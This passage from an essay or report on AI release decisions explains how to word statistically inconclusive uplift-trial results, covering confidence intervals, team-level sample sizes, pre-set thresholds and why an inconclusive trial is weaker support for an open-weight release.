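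Realism and precision both affect how a result can be interpreted. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on routes the study did not test. If the trial was also small, it may not rule out uplift even on the route it tested.

### Wording an inconclusive result

A release decision often relies on a short summary of a trial, and "no significant uplift" is an easy phrase to misread as "no uplift". The summary should give the estimate, the range of effects compatible with the data, and the smallest effect that would have changed the decision. For Active Site's main outcome, it could read as follows:

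Among the novices working alone, 4 of 77 with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the core tasks. The data are compatible with anything from a 10-percentage-point fall in the success rate to a 7-point rise. They rule out the 15-point rise that forecasters expected, but not a doubling of the success rate.

According to the published abstract, AI instead "did not substantially increase" completion. That is fair if only a gain of more than 7 points counts as substantial, but not if a doubling does. Active Site is more careful in its summary for general readers, writing that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect, and that pinpointing the effect would take a larger sample. The summary's range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the effect on the average novice comes from the later statistical model, which also uses results from the separate tasks. The direct comparison of completion rates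 gives 0.24 to 2.62. A release document should state which analysis its range comes from, and whether the researchers chose that analysis before seeing the data.

When participants work in teams, the summary should lead with the number of teams. "None of 15 participants produced a sound plan" and "none of five teams produced a sound plan" could describe the same exercise, but only the second makes clear how little the result rules out. Adding that the true success rate could be as high as 45% would make this limitation obvious.

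Claims that two groups performed equally well need the same care. When three pairs of specialists are compared with three pairs of generalists, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 2.3 standard deviations in each direction. Narrowing that to half a standard deviation in each direction would take more than 30 pairs of each kind. With fewer pairs, it is accurate to say that the exercise could not determine whether specialists have an advantage, but not that AI removed their advantage.

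The developer should set the threshold for concern before the trial and take the sample size into account. In its April scenario exercise, Anthropic would have counted a single credible plan with substantial help from the model as a notable result, provided it also stood out from earlier models' results. This threshold is less strict in a small trial, because fewer participants make it less likely that anyone will produce such a plan. If 10% of participants could produce one, a trial with ten people would see none 35% of the time, and a trial with five teams at the same success rate would see none 59% of the time. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's November decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological weapons, but asks what result would have led to the opposite decision.

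If the range still includes an effect large enough to matter, the trial cannot justify the release by itself. The developer should state in the document what other evidence does, such as expert red-teaming, tests of the model alone or the strength of the safeguards, and what happens if that evidence proves wrong. Righetti argues that a developer may be able to tolerate some uncertainty between large trials if it can still tighten the safeguards on a released model. A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so an inconclusive trial is a much weaker basis for an open release.
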